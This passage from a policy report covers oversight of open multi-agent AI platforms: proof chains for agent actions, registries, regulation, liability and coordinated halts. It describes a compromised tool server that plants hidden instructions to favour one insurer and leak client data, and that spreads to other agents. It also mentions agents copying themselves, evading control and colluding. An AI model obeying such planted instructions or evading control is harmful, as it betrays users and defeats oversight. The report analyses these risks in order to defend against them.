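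Operators could still choose among several answers from their own agents. If a reviewer recommends A in 30% of random runs, an operator that tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting A at least once. Sable prevents this by deriving the model's random choices from a number supplied by the client. The operator would also have to commit to its prompt in advance, because otherwise it could keep changing the wording until the model chose A.

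Researchers have built parts of such a chain. Wang links the layers of one model by requiring the fingerprint of each layer's output to match the fingerprint of the next layer's input. BAID links the turns of one agent. Each new proof covers the previous state, the model's response and the tool results, so the last proof covers the whole task. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts BAID's proving time at about 120 seconds. Linking agents from several operators would also require the operators to agree on what to record and how to identify a task.

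*VET Your Agent* (2025) offers a way to combine methods through an agent's identity document, which specifies the type of proof each component supplies. A small tool could use a cryptographic proof, for example, and a large model could use trusted hardware. The joint claim would then depend on every method used. If Reviewer 1 relied on attestation and Reviewer 2 on repeated computation, the user would have to trust both a chip manufacturer and a checker.

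If the assistant also buys the policy, the chain has to cover its authority to do so. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that people must be able to reconstruct who authorised an action, what limits applied, which counterparty the agent selected and whether that counterparty delivered the service. A proof that the model ran correctly does not establish any of these facts.

The ERC-8004 validation registry is meant to hold the results of such checks, but it had no confirmed main-network deployment by May 2026. Xiong and colleagues describe entries that name the validator and the agent and give a verdict based on repeated computation, attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. Even with a working registry, the user would have to trust the validators. A favourable entry for each of the three reviewers also wouldn't show that the orchestrator had combined their replies correctly.

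## Who can set rules and stop failures when nobody owns the platform

Operators supply proofs, logs and credentials only if they choose to or if someone can force them to. On an open platform, several parties share the power to prevent or stop a failure, and they may not know of one another.

### What each party can do about a compromised tool

Reid and colleagues describe a popular community-run server that many unrelated agents use for tasks such as looking up regulations. Suppose the three insurance reviewers belong to separate, honest firms and all use such a server to look up policy wording. An attacker takes over the server, which still returns the right clauses but adds hidden instructions to favour policy A and send clients' details to the attacker. In the original example, agents also pass the instructions on in their summaries, and within hours agents at dozens of organisations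 that do no business with one another are carrying out the instructions.

The user can shut down the assistant, cancel its access to accounts and avoid these reviewers in future. The potential damage grows with the permissions the user has granted, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The user's most useful decision is therefore which permissions to grant before an attack. Afterwards, the user might switch to three other reviewers without knowing that they rely on the same server.

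Each reviewer's operator has more control. The operator's software can treat everything the server returns as untrusted, quarantine text that looks like an instruction, limit how many actions the agent takes, and disconnect from the server. If the agent has started helper agents, the operator can make them shut down with it, or give each a time limit so that none keeps running unnoticed. But the operator controls only its own agents. It can't repair the server, and it can't warn the other two firms if it doesn't know that they use the server.

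The server's maintainers could end the attack by switching the server off, if they notice the problem and still control the server. The registry operator can check tools before listing them, require signed releases and withdraw a listing. But, as with skill takedowns, withdrawing a listing doesn't stop agents that already use the server from continuing to use it.

A model developer can train its models to give third parties' instructions less weight than the user's, and can run classifiers that look for attacks. If all three reviewers use the same hosted model, one improvement helps all of them. The Frontier Model Forum describes these classifiers as probabilistic, because they reduce an attacker's success rate without guaranteeing that any particular attack will fail. Releasing an improved model also doesn't replace the older open-weight models that operators have already downloaded.

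Standards bodies can specify how to sign a release or announce a withdrawal so that different companies' software can read the signature or the notice, but they can't require anyone to follow the specification.

Governments can compel only those whom their laws cover and whom they can find. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that European authorities can require a company to withdraw an AI system from the market, and can sometimes ask third parties to cut off access to it. But the EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers of models and on providers and deployers of AI systems. An outside firm that only maintains a tool is not a provider of either kind, so its obligations come mostly from contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or responsibility for them.

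### Restrict the agent or join shared infrastructure

Reid and colleagues describe two ways for an organisation to let its agent interact with unfamiliar agents. It can restrict its agent to a narrow set of actions, or it can give the agent broad freedom and join voluntary shared infrastructure for identifying and checking other agents.

A restricted agent might extract data from insurance claims or answer customers from an approved handbook. Such an agent can do little harm even if a hostile agent fools it. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a related rule for higher-risk uses, which is that no agent may combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through the agent.

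The rule makes systems less flexible. The insurance assistant holds the user's details, reads strangers' replies and sends messages to outside agents, so it breaks the rule by doing its job. Its designer could remove the private details before consulting the reviewers, but a reviewer who doesn't know that the house is near a river can't give good advice about floods. However, restricted systems are easier to approve. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't authorise a system if they can't list in advance what it might do.

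The second approach keeps the agent useful for open-ended work. It relies on what Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, where several independent authorities operate in the same domain and participants choose which standards to adopt. The agent connects to infrastructure it trusts, finds other agents that follow the same standards, and verifies that they do.

The drawback of this approach is that it depends on immature systems that attackers can also target. These systems cover only the agents whose operators join. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but it has little reason to issue them to agents that people run on their own machines. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as untrusted, even if it is a member.

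Payments have progressed furthest. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. But a card company sets the rules for everyone in its network, so Agent Pay is weak evidence that infrastructure without a central authority will work.

The two approaches lead to opposite designs for a single agent, but a multi-agent system could use both. One agent, with no wallet and only a few personal details, could consult strangers. Another, which never reads the strangers' replies, could pay only insurer A or B. The strangers could still give bad advice, but they couldn't redirect the money.

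### Curated and open platforms

People who favour curated platforms want someone to be able to check newcomers, remove bad ones and investigate failures. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers "routing third-party integration through directories of vetted tools", with a sandbox for testing anything from outside the directory. It notes that these developers also let users and businesses add their own tools, and it doesn't argue for closing platforms completely. Its members are large AI companies, which would gain influence if they decided which tools most people see.

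Supporters of decentralised systems worry about that influence, and about what happens when the party in charge fails. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that centralised designs create "bottlenecks and single points of failure". The warning is about planners that assign work to agents, but it also applies to registries. If an attacker takes over the only registry, or its owner excludes a competitor, nobody has an alternative. The paper prefers decentralised designs, but it also states their main difficulty, which is that agents need robust ways to coordinate when some of them are hostile.

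Openness also lets outsiders find problems. Security firms could count the malicious skills on ClawHub because anyone could download the listings, and researchers could trace fake reviews under ERC-8004 because the blockchains are public. The owner of a private directory could hide similar problems, or fail to look for them. But outside researchers could only report the malicious skills and relied on ClawHub's operator and the hosting platforms to remove them.

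ClawHub therefore shows that a platform can combine open entry with central removal. ERC-8004 is more decentralized because no operator runs its registries. This protects honest participants from arbitrary exclusion, but it also protects dishonest ones. Reid and colleagues warn that on a platform without any central authority, "no party can enforce shutdown" once agents have begun copying themselves and evading control.

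Checks before entry are the weaker argument for curation, because a page that a tool links to can change after the tool is accepted. This happened with AIR's test skill, which the maintainers of one curated collection had accepted. The power to remove a tool after a failure, and to require its publisher to explain what happened, is harder to replace. Several registries could share this power by honouring one another's withdrawals, so that no single owner controlled entry. They would need to agree on what evidence justifies a withdrawal and how a publisher can appeal.

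A central service also doesn't have to restrict entry. Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free certificates to websites, became almost universal without deciding which sites deserved one. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent and that no single party has the standing or funding to build it. Such a service would make impersonation harder but wouldn't remove harmful agents, so it would settle only part of the dispute.

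### Rules and standards in late 2026

**United States.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative began with a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury adds that NIST's AI centre also invited finance, healthcare and education organisations to describe their difficulties with agents. None of these steps placed duties on companies.

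Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. Under the framework, organisations should choose suitable tasks and limit their agents' powers before deployment, according to the digital ministry's summary, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. An update on 20 May added guidance on multi-agent risks, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*.

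IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers organisations that use other companies' agents as well as those that build their own. It states that humans must remain accountable but acknowledges that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". In October, Singapore's government released a kit for testing which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what it decides, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026).

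Singapore may add more rules. The government was reviewing its safeguards in October (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). In November, a minister told parliament that Singapore was developing standards with industry and other countries (AsiaOne, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026).

**European Union.** The AI Act doesn't define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Most of the demanding duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

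Whether the insurance agents count as high-risk depends on their intended use. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so a reviewer that only compares home insurance would probably fall outside it. The user's general assistant might still count as high-risk because, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines from May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other materials suggest that such uses are feasible.

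European standards bodies are writing technical standards that will specify how to meet the duties, and as of early 2026 they aimed to finish by the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues cite a report from The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that these standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent system can't currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An assistant that recruits different strangers for each task could easily have this problem.

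A separate EU code of practice applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It is voluntary, but developers who follow it are presumed to have met the corresponding legal duties. The code lists collusion with other AI systems as one source of risk.

**Industry guidance.** The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving agents only the access they need and asking a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. It accepts that people can't review every output of a multi-agent system. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems and found five threats that none of them covered. The highest-scoring framework, from the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, covered 65.3% overall. These scores are rough, partly because the researchers used AI to generate the threats. They also state that no framework covered more than half of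 any category, which is hard to reconcile with the 65.3% figure.

None of these measures directly tests whether a joint decision rests on independent and accurate judgments.

| Measure | What it could add to the insurance case | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST initiative | A common way to identify the reviewers and their permissions | Whether they judged independently |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on each organisation's agents, and people who answer for them | Who answers for the combined recommendation |
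| EU high-risk duties | Logs and human oversight for any system that counts as high-risk | How to connect the records of several operators |
| EU code of practice | An assessment of whether a model might collude | Whether these three reviewers did collude |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | A request for approval before the purchase | Whether the user can check the advice |

### Liability when no agent is decisive

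Suppose the user buys policy A, suffers a flood and wants compensation for the uninsured damage. The user can't sue an agent, because it isn't a legal person, and so has to find a person or company responsible for the agent. Citizens can't sue under the AI Act itself, though Gardhouse and colleagues note that they can sue under other EU laws when someone violates their rights. Nannini and colleagues list the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that agent providers have to consider.

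Singapore's cyber and digital agencies warned on 6 November that users, too, remain responsible for how they use personal agents and may be liable for the agents' actions, depending on the circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026). If the assistant had passed on someone else's medical details, for example, that person might have a claim against the user.

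Better records can help an investigator work out which agent caused a loss. Giving agents their own credentials would improve these records. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that most current systems reuse the credentials of a person or service, which makes it hard to tell who did what.

Records can't help when harm arises from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Suppose the first reviewer compares prices, the second compares complaint records and the third compares how clearly the policies are written. Policy A wins on all three. The user never mentioned the river, and nobody asked about floods. No reviewer made a mistake, and replacing any one review would still leave A ahead by two to one.

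Under a common legal test, a defendant caused a loss only if it would not have happened without the defendant's action. Each reviewer could truthfully say that the loss would have happened anyway. Some legal systems address this by letting a victim recover the full loss from any one of several wrongdoers, but that doesn't help if nobody did anything wrong.

Dividing the loss equally among the reviewers' owners would also work badly on an open platform. If the loss is $90,000 and there are three reviewers, each owner would owe $30,000. But if the seller of A had secretly registered two of the reviewers through companies with no money, the user would recover only $30,000, all of it from the one honest firm.

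Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a decisive agent. The assistant's provider is the natural candidate in the insurance case, because it has a contract with the user, it designed how the assistant chooses reviewers, and the user can find it. It could compensate the user and then try to recover money from any reviewer at fault. But a provider that had to pay for strangers' mistakes would probably consult only firms it knew and could sue, which would push its assistant towards a curated platform.

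### Coordinated halts and incident sharing

Several organisations would have to act together to stop the compromised server quickly. Registries would have to withdraw it, platforms to block connections to it, and operators to stop affected agents and their helpers. Someone would then have to restore a safe version, and users would need to know which decisions to reconsider.

Reid and colleagues find precedents for most of these steps. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move too fast, software registries restore earlier versions, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to attacks. Agent platforms lack a way to do all this across companies. By August 2026, no standards body had brought the operators together, and it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt.

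Legal protection matters because a halt can do damage. If the warning is false, honest businesses lose access to a tool they need, and an attacker could invent a warning to disable a competitor. But waiting for certainty gives a real attack more time to spread. One compromise would be to block a suspected tool briefly on limited evidence, require stronger evidence to extend the block, and agree on who compensates those who lose money. Meanwhile, each operator can set its own limits on spending, actions and running time without anyone else's consent.

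Operators also need to hear about incidents in time. Reid and colleagues note that the main public databases, including the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, record harms only after they become public. Companies often find subtler failures internally and have reason to keep quiet about them to protect their reputations. In the insurance case, each of the three firms might dismiss one strange reply as a glitch, but the three replies together would point to the shared server.

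Organisations with a common contract can require one another to report incidents, but on an open platform they can only agree to do so voluntarily. After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act requires authorities to act and the system's provider to investigate. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement for providers to report their findings. They propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already supply under the Act.

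The first firm to notice the problem could warn other operators early without revealing anything about its clients. It could share the server's address, the time of the strange reply and a fingerprint of the added instructions. The other operators could then search their own logs for a match and disconnect from the server, without disclosing whose insurance they had reviewed.
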